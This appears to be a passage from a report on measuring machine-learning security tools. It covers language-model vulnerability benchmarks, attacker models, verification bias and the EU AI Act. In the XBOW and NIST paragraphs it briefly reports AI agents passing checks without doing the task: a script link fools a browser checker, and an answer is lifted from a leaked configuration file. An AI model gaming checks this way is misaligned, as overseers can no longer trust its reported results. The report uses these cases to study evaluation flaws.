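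Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then looked at six other published defences for the same protocol. Two were published without a false positive rate, and the rate reported for a third was for its attack-testing tool, not the defence. For the remaining three, the rate depended on choices that differed from paper to paper. MCPShield wrongly refused between 2.4% and 29.4% of harmless servers, depending on which language model it used. MindGuard's rate ranged from 0.5% to 38.9%, depending on the threshold. Each team had also collected its own test data. The seven headline figures are therefore not directly comparable, because they use different definitions of an error and were measured on different texts.

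Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used a corpus fixed before the run and did not test adaptive attacks. Fixed test sets have generally overstated how well defences protect against attackers who adapt to them.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Many robustness tests assume an attacker who can compute the model's gradient, which shows how the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Computing it directly requires access to the model's parameters. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues challenged this assumption in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they found no concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade an intrusion detector in practice, and argued that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model were more practical.

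The objection applies well to network intrusion detection, because outsiders normally can't see the detector's parameters or scores, and the features of network traffic are so closely linked that an attacker can't change one without affecting others. *A No-Defense Defense* concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their small benefit in this setting. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* complains more broadly that papers often warn of a "real attack" but describe it too vaguely to withstand scrutiny. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers specify what an attacker knows, found no comprehensive account of realistic attackers' abilities and limits in research on defences.

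*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges the objection that an attacker may lack the gradients used in its experiments, and answers that the attacker could search by trial and error instead. It assumes this attacker would follow much the same strategy, with random choices in place of calculated ones. But random search may need many more attempts, so the attack's success may again depend on how many attempts the defender allows.

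The other reply is that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, as *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* points out. A threat model that grants full knowledge therefore already includes every weaker attacker with the same freedom to alter inputs. If a detector withstands all the allowed changes, it doesn't matter how a real attacker would look for them. Biggio and colleagues also argue for assuming a well-informed attacker, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails when the secret gets out. The lack of recorded cases is also weak evidence, since the owner of a network may never learn how an intruder chose the traffic that got through.

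A detector that withstands the strongest attacker will also withstand weaker ones, but failing against the strongest shows very little about how it would do against the others. In the Android competition, C-PCT caught 0.2% of the malware when the attacker knew the features and saw the scores, and 35.8% when the attacker had access to neither and had to alter working apps. The second figure is more useful to a company for as long as it keeps its detector's features and scores private.

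## Can language models tell real vulnerabilities from safe code?

Attackers and defenders both now use language models to search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could exploit. False alarms take little of an attacker's time, because the attacker can try each suspected flaw and keep whatever works, but a defender has to investigate them all. According to the trade publication SC Media, the security company Contrast Security scanned 1.8 million lines of code with a Claude model for $315 and got 3,560 findings. Contrast estimated that checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineering time. Contrast sells rival tools, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but even at five minutes per finding, the checking would cost far more than the scan.

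How well a model appears to do this job depends heavily on the test and the measure.

### The AWS Deception Benchmark

In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a test called the Deception Benchmark. Its safe samples contain patterns that usually indicate a vulnerability, along with a protection that prevents exploitation. AWS's *The state of AI for security* gives the example of a web application that uses a visitor's input in a database query. This looks vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. But the code sends the input separately from the query, so the database never runs it as a command.

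The benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, of which 9,695 count towards the score. In 6,988 of these, a vulnerable and a safe version differ by a small fix. In the other 2,707, whether the code is vulnerable depends on where it runs. For example, a flaw may let an attacker make a server send requests to other machines on its internal network, but a network rule supplied with the code may block them.

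AWS publishes the samples without labels and doesn't reveal which ones are scored. Testers submit their models' answers for scoring, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. Several reviewers check each label independently. If they can't settle a disagreement, AWS moves the sample to the unscored pool instead of changing its label. It repeats the review until fewer than 3% of the scored samples are in dispute. A human review of 100 random scored samples found no errors, which is good evidence that the error rate is below about 3%. Removing disputed samples may make the test less ambiguous than real code, much as dropping ambiguous apps does for malware datasets.

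AWS tested 12 models from five companies with two prompts. The "direct" prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable, and the other asked the model to prove that an attacker could exploit it. The table shows three of the models. The last column applies the base-rate formula to code in which 1% of samples are vulnerable.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | False positive rate | Vulnerabilities missed | Precision at a 1% base rate |
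|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 60.2% | 81.0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 77.7% | 10.1% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 77.3% | 41.5% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof of exploit | 79.3% | 24.9% | 16.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 54.9% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, proof of exploit | 58.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.4, when asked for proof, and Opus 5, when asked directly, have almost the same accuracy, and the 0.4-point gap is within sampling error. But a security team would get very different results from them. Suppose a company scans 10,000 pieces of code, 100 of them vulnerable, and the error rates from the test hold. GPT-5.4 would find 66 of the 100 vulnerabilities and raise about 1,000 false alarms, while Opus 5 would find 95 and raise about 4,100. Choosing Opus 5 would mean checking roughly 110 more false alarms for each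 additional vulnerability found. That may be worthwhile for software that runs a power station but not for a low-risk internal tool.

Changing the prompt works much like moving a classification threshold. When AWS asked for proof instead of asking directly, all 12 models raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities. Opus 5's accuracy lead over GPT-5.4 also shrank from 17 percentage points to less than two. No model got both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use.

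These error rates probably don't apply to ordinary code. AWS generated the samples with the help of leading models, then discarded or made harder the ones that models easily got right. Most real code contains fewer traps, so the false positive rate on it is likely to be lower. The filtering can also distort comparisons between models, because it removes samples that were easy for the models used as filters, but not those that are easy only for models released later.

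Each model also had to answer in a single pass, without using tools or running the code. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* cautions that the results do not directly measure complete security products. The system described in Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), for example, uses separate agents to try to disprove each finding, and one model can check another's work. AWS argues that extra passes won't help a model that can't recognize an effective protection. This is plausible when a model checks itself, but AWS did not test it, and a second model or a tool may detect protections that the first model misses. AWS has a commercial interest because it sells security services, although its own model, Nova 2 Lite, ranked ninth of the 12 when asked for proof.

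The newest models in the results are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The results do not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had judged to have crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Guessing a newer model's score from the trend would be risky, because newer models did not always do better. With direct prompting, Claude's false positive rate fell from 95.7% for Opus 4.8 to 41.5% for Opus 5. But when OpenAI's models were asked for proof, their accuracy fell from 77.7% for GPT-5.4 to 62.9% for GPT-5.5 and 58.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

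GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest accuracy of the 12 models when asked for proof, yet it ranks first on Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, where Opus 5 is third. That benchmark combines recall and precision in finding vulnerabilities in application code, and Vercel ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a very high effort setting. A model can be good at searching an application for flaws but poor at judging a sample designed to mislead.

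### How earlier datasets inflated the scores

Most older tests use code from open-source projects, with labels taken from bug-fix commits. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared manual checks of seven such datasets. In the popular BigVul dataset, only 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable were. The figure was 60% or less for every dataset except SVEN, a small collection labeled by hand, where it was 94%. Data leakage was also common. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training set, and in another dataset 18.9% did. Random splits could also put a repaired function in the training set and its vulnerable version in the test set.

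Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, from four of the existing ones. They labeled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function changed by a security fix, or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. They removed duplicates and put the most recent 10% of the code in the test set. Then they fine-tuned several models, including StarCoder2, which has seven billion parameters:

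| StarCoder2 | Accuracy | F1 | Vulnerabilities missed at a false positive rate of at most 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% | 96.8% |
| Trained and tested on PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% | 89.6% |

StarCoder2's accuracy was slightly higher on PrimeVul than on BigVul. But only 695 of the 25,911 functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so calling every function safe would be 97.3% accurate, and none of the five open models that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned beat that. F1 also fell partly because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul. The last column, which does not depend on how common vulnerabilities are, shows that StarCoder2 was already missing more than two-thirds of them on BigVul.

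Higher scores may not require understanding of security. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), the best fine-tuned language model had an F1 of 20.69%. A simple classifier that used only code metrics, such as a function's length and complexity, had an F1 of 20.32%. Random guessing would give about 4%, so both had learned something useful, but perhaps only that long and complicated functions contain more flaws.

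*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) describes a classifier that matched leading detectors using only how often each word appeared in a function, a result similar to the one for VulDeePecker. The paper also reports that for more than 90% of the functions in the most widely used datasets, it was impossible to tell from the function alone whether it made the program vulnerable. For example, one function in the machine learning library TensorFlow divides by a number it receives from other code. The program will crash if that number is zero, but a check that prevents this could be anywhere else in the program.

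Of the 81 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Risse and colleagues surveyed, 88% tested whether models could classify single functions as vulnerable or safe. Most samples in such a dataset do not contain enough information to establish that there is a flaw. A model could still make an informed guess, since a function that never checks for zero is riskier than one that does, so a high score is not evidence that the model has found the flaw.

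### Testing a function against its own repair

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) introduced VulnPatchPairs, a dataset that pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version. The two versions share most of their text, so a model that relies on the project's coding style will usually label both the same way. Leading detectors did barely better than chance on this dataset, partly because many of its labels are wrong. Ding and colleagues found that only 36% of the functions labeled vulnerable really were. In each of the remaining pairs, a perfect detector would call both versions safe and be marked wrong on one.

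The PrimeVul dataset, which is labeled more accurately than earlier datasets, includes pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. StarCoder2 classified both functions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and called both safe in 88.3%. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on the pairs, even when asked to reason step by step.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, worked out what random guessing looks like on such a test. Suppose a model flags any function with probability p, regardless of what the code does. Then

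both functions correct = p(1 − p)

both functions wrong = p(1 − p)

both flagged = p²

both cleared = (1 − p)²

F1 = 2p/(1 + 2p)

Flagging more often is enough to raise this model's F1, up to 0.67 when it flags everything. Its "net score", the share of pairs in which it labels both members correctly minus the share in which it labels both incorrectly, is zero for any p.

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran seven models through companies' online services on six sets of pairs. These are some of the results for 1,000 pairs from their own set:

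| Model | Both correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 0.59 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have the same F1, but Grok's net score is more than twice as high. Across the 42 combinations of model and dataset, F1 correlated at 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, but at only 0.16 with the share of pairs it got right. Ranking these models by F1 therefore mostly ranks them by how readily they flag code as vulnerable.

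The share of pairs judged correctly can mislead too. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beats Opus 4.8 by that measure, but it also gets many more pairs completely wrong, and its net score is lower. A coin flip would get 25% of the pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models tested, but it would also get 25% completely wrong.

The net score equals recall minus the false positive rate, because pairs in which the model flags both functions add the same amount to each. On a balanced set of pairs, accuracy is therefore (1 + net score)/2. Accuracy on such a set measures how well the model tells the two versions apart, which F1 does not, but it doesn't show how many of the errors are misses and how many are false alarms. In the AWS test, recall minus the false positive rate is 56 points for GPT-5.4 when asked for proof and 53 points for Opus 5 when asked directly.

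For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was too close to zero to distinguish from guessing at a fixed rate. Nearly all the models gave the vulnerable function and its patched version the same answer more often than independent guesses would, which suggests they were responding to the text the two versions share. The text still contains usable information, since a simple linear classifier that Cichoń and Dmitruk trained on the internal activations of open models scored the vulnerable function above its patched version in 78% of length-matched pairs. The same models' own verdicts ranked the two correctly only 50% to 57% of the time. But ranking two versions is easier than judging one alone, and the classifier seems to rely partly on the kind of code that patches add.

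### Leaked tests, truncated code and changing models

The way researchers run a language model can also change its score. In their review of 72 papers, Evertz and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls:

- poisoned training data
- unchecked labels written by a language model
- data leakage
- training on text written by other models
- spurious correlations
- input cut short to fit the model
- sensitivity to the prompt
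- applying results from one model to others
- failure to identify the exact model used

The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found in them. The last pitfall was the most common, fully present in 73.6% of papers, none of which mentioned it.

A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several versions that behave quite differently. Evertz and colleagues used three of these versions to repeat a published experiment on detecting hateful posts. One version had 82% recall and 87% precision, and another had 41% recall and 96% precision. Open models vary too, because people often run compressed copies to save memory. Attempts to extract a secret from one CodeLlama model succeeded 18% of the time without compression and 70% of the time with the heaviest compression.

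Truncation can remove the flaw that a model is supposed to find. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection in the review, eight used at least one model that could process at most 512 tokens. In three popular datasets, 42% to 65% of the vulnerable functions are longer than that. If the faulty line comes after the cutoff, it is missing from the model's input, and a correct answer has to be based on something else in the function.

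Cichoń and Dmitruk found that GPT-5.2 ran out of tokens before giving a verdict on 19.3% of samples when they limited its output to 1,024 tokens, the limit in PrimeVul's released settings. With 32,768 tokens, it always gave a verdict. Raising the limit changed the share of correct pairs by about two percentage points on 90 pairs, a small and uncertain effect. Using another language model to read the verdicts usually made almost no difference, but with one such judge, GPT-5.2's share of correct pairs fell from 11.1% to 6.4%.

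In the leakage experiment by Evertz and colleagues, adding test cases to the fine-tuning data raised F1. It is harder to tell whether test cases were in the data used for a commercial model's pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. The researchers gave seven models the first half of 100 descriptions of code changes from PrimeVul and asked for the rest, then did the same with 100 functions. None of the models completed any of them, even approximately. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 full descriptions, in case its safety training was suppressing memorized text, but this did not help. They searched the web archives listed as training data for GPT-3 as well and found no links to the projects.

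This mainly shows that the models had not memorized the text word for word, although Evertz and colleagues call it strong evidence against leakage. A model may have learned from a description of a flaw which function contained it, without being able to reproduce the function. AWS avoided the problem by writing new samples.

### Counting only findings that a program confirms

Another way to establish ground truth is to attack the software and count a finding only if a program confirms that the attack worked. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes how the security company XBOW does this with AI agents that attack software to find vulnerabilities ("offsec" is short for offensive security).

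Because of the low base rate, asking a language model whether a suspected vulnerability is real leaves a great many false positives. Letting the agent run commands isn't enough either. In one case, an agent thought it had read a password file on the target but had actually read its own. XBOW therefore has the agent supply evidence, which ordinary code without any AI then checks:

1. To test whether an attacker can read private files, the tester plants a file containing a long random string on the server. An agent that returns the string must have gained access to it, because it could not have guessed it.
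2. To test for SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests, one meant to make the database pause for one second and the other for five. The checking program sends both and measures the difference.
3. To test whether an attacker can run a script in a visitor's browser, the program opens the agent's link in a real browser and checks that the script runs on the target site.

By the time of the talk, XBOW had used these methods to report 174 vulnerabilities in software from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged applications, and had about 650 more issues waiting.

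The checking program can also have flaws. XBOW's browser check did not restrict the type of link, so an agent could pass by submitting a link that was itself a script, without finding any flaw in the target. Planted strings are harder to fake, but they can leak. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that agents in its evaluations found the answer to one hacking challenge in a configuration file left within their reach. The program would have accepted that answer even though the agent had not broken into anything.

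The designer also has to choose how much evidence to require. To show that an attacker can read any file on a server, an agent could supply one request that returns the server's password file, or a script that fetches whatever file the checker specifies. Dolan-Gavitt notes that accepting the single request lets through more false positives, while requiring the script misses more real flaws. Some types of flaw, such as mistakes in a program's rules about who may do what, are hard to check automatically.

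Even sound evidence proves only that something happened, and someone still has to decide whether the software is supposed to allow it. For example, many home storage servers deliberately let their users read every file, so an agent that reads a file on one of them has not found a vulnerability.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

Curl is a program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and servers, with more than 20 billion installations. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* what happened when someone with access scanned curl with it.

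The report on 178,000 lines of code listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", where "confirmed" meant that the relevant code had been read again. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives about behavior that curl's documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug.

Five findings, only one of them correct, are too few to estimate precision. The report was also more useful than that figure suggests, because it described about 20 ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives. Stenberg thought the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, since earlier AI tools had found more in curl, though he acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs left to find. He also wrote that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyzer.

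A later scan came with more evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a "reproducer" for triggering the problem. The curl team's verdicts, as reported by Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, were:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

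Precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct and 91% if any real bug does. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the same 45 findings might have scored higher a year earlier. The reproducers could help show that curl misbehaved, but not whether the misbehavior was a security problem. The proposed fix for the completely wrong finding would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

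### Why a clean scan doesn't show that code is safe

One successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but proving that it is safe requires ruling out every possible attack:

vulnerable: the attack succeeds for at least one input x

safe: the attack fails for every input x

A tester can try only some of the possible inputs. Failed attempts are evidence that code is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tester was to find a flaw if one existed. XBOW attacked each application 100 times with each type of attack. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in each independent attempt, all 100 will fail about 37% of the time. If it can't find the right approach, more attempts won't help.

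A nearly clean scan can be weak evidence that code is safe. In May, the Mythos scan of curl found one vulnerability and no errors in how curl handles memory. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release that would fix 22, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward by several weeks. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after May, but flaws can also go unnoticed for decades. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Security Affairs) covers a different release, which fixed 18 vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE found six of them, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

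Different tools find different flaws, and the same tool can find different flaws each time it runs. Contrast Security ran one AI scanner three times on the same 50,000 lines of code, and the findings agreed only about 17% of the time. Cloudflare reports that each model it tries finds a different share of the bugs in the same code.

The "safe" labels in a benchmark are also hard to verify. A program can confirm a vulnerability by exploiting it, but AWS acknowledges that no comparable test exists for safe code. Its safe labels ultimately depend on reviewers' judgment that the protection works. In datasets built from bug fixes, "safe" often means only that nobody has reported a flaw.

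Showing that a flaw is harmless is especially difficult when the protection is elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (2026) describes an AI agent that reassessed 9,967 high-severity warnings from two commercial cloud security tools, using information about the systems they came from. It lowered the severity of 58.5% and raised that of 16.6%. The most common pattern involved resources that were not connected to anything. The agent's developers at Sola Security then checked the facts behind its decisions against the live systems. The facts matched in 99.4% of the cases they could check, or 81% if every case they could not check counted as wrong.

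These checks covered the facts but not the agent's severity ratings. The developers point out that showing a finding to be safe means ruling out every path to it, yet their agent needs less evidence to lower a rating than to raise it. This shortens the list of urgent warnings, but if the agent overlooks a path, a real vulnerability gets a lower rating and may go unfixed for much longer.

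## What should a security evaluation report besides accuracy?

A buyer can check for most of the failures described so far, and each check may change the buyer's verdict on a tool. In this invented example, a company is considering a malware detector whose vendor advertises 99% accuracy. The vendor tested it on 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, and measured a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows how the company's verdict changes as it runs its own tests.

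| Test | Malware caught | False alarms a day | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test | 99% | 200 | Too many alarms to read |
| Stricter threshold, new test files | 94% | 44 | Acceptable |
| Same test, labels audited | 94% | 36 | Slightly better |
| Later files from other sources | 74% | 50 | Acceptable, but needs frequent updates |
| Only malware that the existing antivirus misses | 50% | 50 | Worth the cost if malware is common enough |
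| The same malware, altered by an attacker | 20% at most | 50 | Weak against a determined attacker |
| Silent live trial | Unknown | 54 | Worth using as a second check |

### The decision, the costs and the base rate

Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, advises researchers to match a study's design to the decision it will inform. Here the decision is whether to hold a file until an analyst examines it. The company receives 20,000 new program files a day, and its analysts can examine 80. It estimates that a false alarm costs $20, which covers ten minutes of an analyst's time and the employee's wait. It estimates that a malicious file that gets through costs $2,000 on average; most do little harm, but a few lead to expensive break-ins. Catching one more malicious file is therefore worth up to 100 false alarms.

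Nobody knows the base rate exactly, so the company uses a range. It has recorded about two confirmed malicious files a day, but there could be as many as 20 if every suspicious file that nobody had time to examine was malware. The base rate is therefore between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

At the vendor's false positive rate of 1%, the detector would raise 200 false alarms a day, and its precision would be between 1% and 9%. This calculation takes a few minutes, needs no new data, and is enough to reject the vendor's threshold.

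### The threshold and the final test

The company uses a separate set of validation files to find a threshold with a false positive rate of about 0.2%, or 40 false alarms a day. This leaves the analysts enough time to investigate real malware and handle busy days. The company records the threshold before looking at the final test files, so that those files can't influence the choice.

The final test has 50,000 benign files and 2,000 malicious ones. The results, with 95% intervals, are:

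- Recall is 1,880 out of 2,000, or 94% (93% to 95%).
- The false positive rate is 110 out of 50,000, or 0.22% (0.18% to 0.26%).
- At 20,000 files a day, that makes 44 false alarms a day on average (36 to 52).
- Precision is about 4% at the lowest base rate and 30% at the highest.

The wide range for precision comes almost entirely from the uncertain base rate, so a larger test set would not narrow it much. The interval for false alarms is for the long-run average, and single days will vary more, especially if one software update adds dozens of unfamiliar files at once.

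### Labels, time and source

The analysts then examine all 110 apparent false alarms and find that 20 are malware the antivirus engines had missed. The false positive rate drops to 0.18%, or 36 false alarms a day.

They also examine a random sample of 200 files labeled malicious and find that ten are harmless commercial programs with obfuscated code. The detector flagged all ten, so it has probably learned to repeat the engines' mistake. Correcting for these labeling errors leaves recall at about 94%. But very few of the benign test files are obfuscated, so the test can't measure how many false alarms such programs would cause at the company.

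So far the test files have come from the vendor's collection and from the same period as the training data. To test the detector on later files, the company asks for the version released in January and runs it on benign files collected from its own network between January and June, and on malware from a supplier that does not share samples with the vendor. Recall falls steadily from 86% in the first month to 62% in the sixth, averaging 74%. False alarms rise to 50 a day.

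The detector had hardly aged in the first month, so the initial drop from 94% to 86% probably comes more from the new source than from aging. The vendor releases a new version every six months, and if each one ages the same way, the company should expect an average recall of 74%. Updates every three months would raise it to about 81%.

### What the detector adds to existing tools

As a simple baseline, the company uses a rule that flags any program that has no digital signature and appears on only one or two of its computers. The rule raises about as many false alarms as the detector but catches only 58% of the malware, so the more complex tool does have an advantage.

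The company's antivirus product already catches 65% of the same malware. The detector catches half of the rest, or 17.5% of the total. With two to 20 malicious files a day, that is 0.35 to 3.5 extra files caught daily. The 50 false alarms cost $1,000 a day, so the detector must catch at least one extra malicious file every two days to be worth using. That requires about three or more malicious files a day, a base rate of 1 in 7,000. The company's estimate of the base rate is too uncertain to show whether the detector is worth using.

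### Testing against a stated attacker

The company can write down its threat model using the headings in a NIST taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The company's attacker wants to get a malicious file past the finished detector. The attacker can change the file in any way that keeps it working and has 20 attempts. The attacker sees whether each attempt succeeded but does not know the detector's features or the score.

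The company's testers take 200 malicious files that the antivirus misses and the detector catches. With up to 20 attempts per file, they get 120 past both tools. The detector still catches the other 40%, so its recall on malware that the antivirus misses falls from 50% to 20%. A more skilled attacker might get more files through, so 20% is an upper limit. The detector can still be useful against malware that criminals send to thousands of companies without adapting it to any of them.

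If the vendor retrains the detector on files from its customers, an attacker could also plant misleading files in the training data. Biggio (2024) notes in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* that testers have to simulate both kinds of attack against the particular system.

### A silent live trial

In a silent trial, the detector runs on live data and records its verdicts, but it blocks nothing and the company does not rely on it. Analysts examine the recorded alarms. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that tests before release are not enough because most take place in controlled settings that can't account for real-world conditions. Their report mainly concerns generative AI, but they consider its concepts relevant to other machine learning.

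In the first two weeks, the detector raises 130 alarms a day, far more than expected from the tests. Most come from an accounting program with obfuscated code, the kind of software flagged in the label audit. The company exempts files signed by that program's publisher. This removes most of the extra alarms, but an attacker who steals the publisher's signing key could then get malware past the detector.

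The company has now adjusted the system to fit those two weeks, so they no longer provide an independent test. It runs the trial for another four weeks, with these results:

- The company receives 560,000 files, and the detector flags 1,540 that the antivirus had passed, or 55 a day.
- Of these, 42 are malware and 1,498 are false alarms, which makes the precision 2.7%.
- The false alarms cost about $30,000, and at $2,000 each, stopping the 42 malicious files would have saved $84,000.

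The detector is therefore worth using as long as a missed malicious file costs more than about $700. An evaluation should report this break-even cost because the $2,000 is a guess, and readers may prefer their own estimate. The trial can't show how employees will react when it blocks their files, or how attackers will respond once they notice the detector.

### Verification bias

The trial gives no recall figure because the analysts examined only the files that the detector flagged. Nobody knows how much malware was in the other 558,460 files. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this problem verification bias. It arises when the result of the test under evaluation affects which cases are checked.

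Let r be the true recall, v₁ the share of flagged attacks that someone confirms, and v₀ the share of missed attacks that come to light in some other way. Then

apparent recall = (r × v₁) / (r × v₁ + (1 − r) × v₀)

Suppose the detector catches half the attacks and analysts confirm all of those, but only one in ten of the missed attacks is discovered, perhaps because an employee notices something odd. The apparent recall is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If no missed attacks are discovered, apparent recall is 100% for any detector that catches at least one attack.

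Analysts can measure precision and the number of false alarms from the alarms alone, so these metrics don't have this problem. But the bias can carry over into later versions of the detector. If the vendor retrains it only on files that analysts have examined, the new version learns nothing from the attacks the old one missed.

**Random checks of unflagged files** can correct the bias in principle. If analysts examine a random 1% of these files, each piece of malware they find represents about 100 that the detector missed. But malware is so rare that a small sample will probably contain none. Suppose the detector missed 42 malicious files, as many as it caught. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged files would have a 93% chance of containing none of them. Finding no malware in the sample would be consistent with up to about 1,700 missed files, so the recall could be as low as 2%.

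Sampling is more efficient if analysts concentrate on files that scored just below the threshold. Suppose they sample 500 of the 5,585 highest-scoring unflagged files and find three pieces of malware. This suggests about 34 missed files in that group, and a recall of 42/(42 + 34), or 55%. With only three finds, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 30% to 86%. The estimate also leaves out malware with very low scores, which is what a skilled attacker tries to produce.

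The company can also keep the unflagged files and scan them again some months later with updated antivirus products. This covers every file and takes little effort, but it misses any malware that the products still don't recognize.

**Planted attacks** provide cases with known answers. A tester disarms 100 pieces of malware and sends them through the company's normal channels during the trial, without telling the analysts. The detector flags 58 of them, a recall of 58% with an interval of 48% to 68%. The analysts recognize 49 of those 58 as malware, so 49% of the planted files end in a correct decision. Tests on stored files would not have measured the analysts' mistakes.

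But the 58% applies only to the kinds of attack the tester chose to plant, and disarming a file may change features the detector uses. Planting files also doesn't measure how many real attacks arrive. If the detector caught real malware at the same rate, the 42 it found would imply about 72 in total and 30 missed. That is close to the estimate from the random checks, but both estimates are rough and could leave out the same unfamiliar attacks.

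### What official texts require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act sets binding rules for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics. Where appropriate, the systems must also include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

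Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act does not set a minimum score or mention recall, false positives or base rates. It leaves the measurement methods to future work, which the Commission must encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the following dates:

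- The duties apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification.
- They apply from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a product covered by EU safety law, or are such a product themselves.
- Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

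The company's malware detector would probably fall outside Article 15. The act covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but an explanatory passage, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Security software built into connected devices is less clearly excluded. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document in which the Commission expected such components to count as high-risk. The 2026 amendment has since narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, which may exclude many of these components.

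The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues advises researchers who propose a defense to try to break it themselves, and to measure accuracy and robustness together. NIST's publications on testing AI are voluntary, and the taxonomy states that it sets no legal standard. It also makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept.

NIST also released two drafts on testing in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January, introduces a draft of practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, from August, is closer to the malware example because it covers statistical machine learning models as well as language models. It describes a four-stage method for designing tests around an organization's own objectives.

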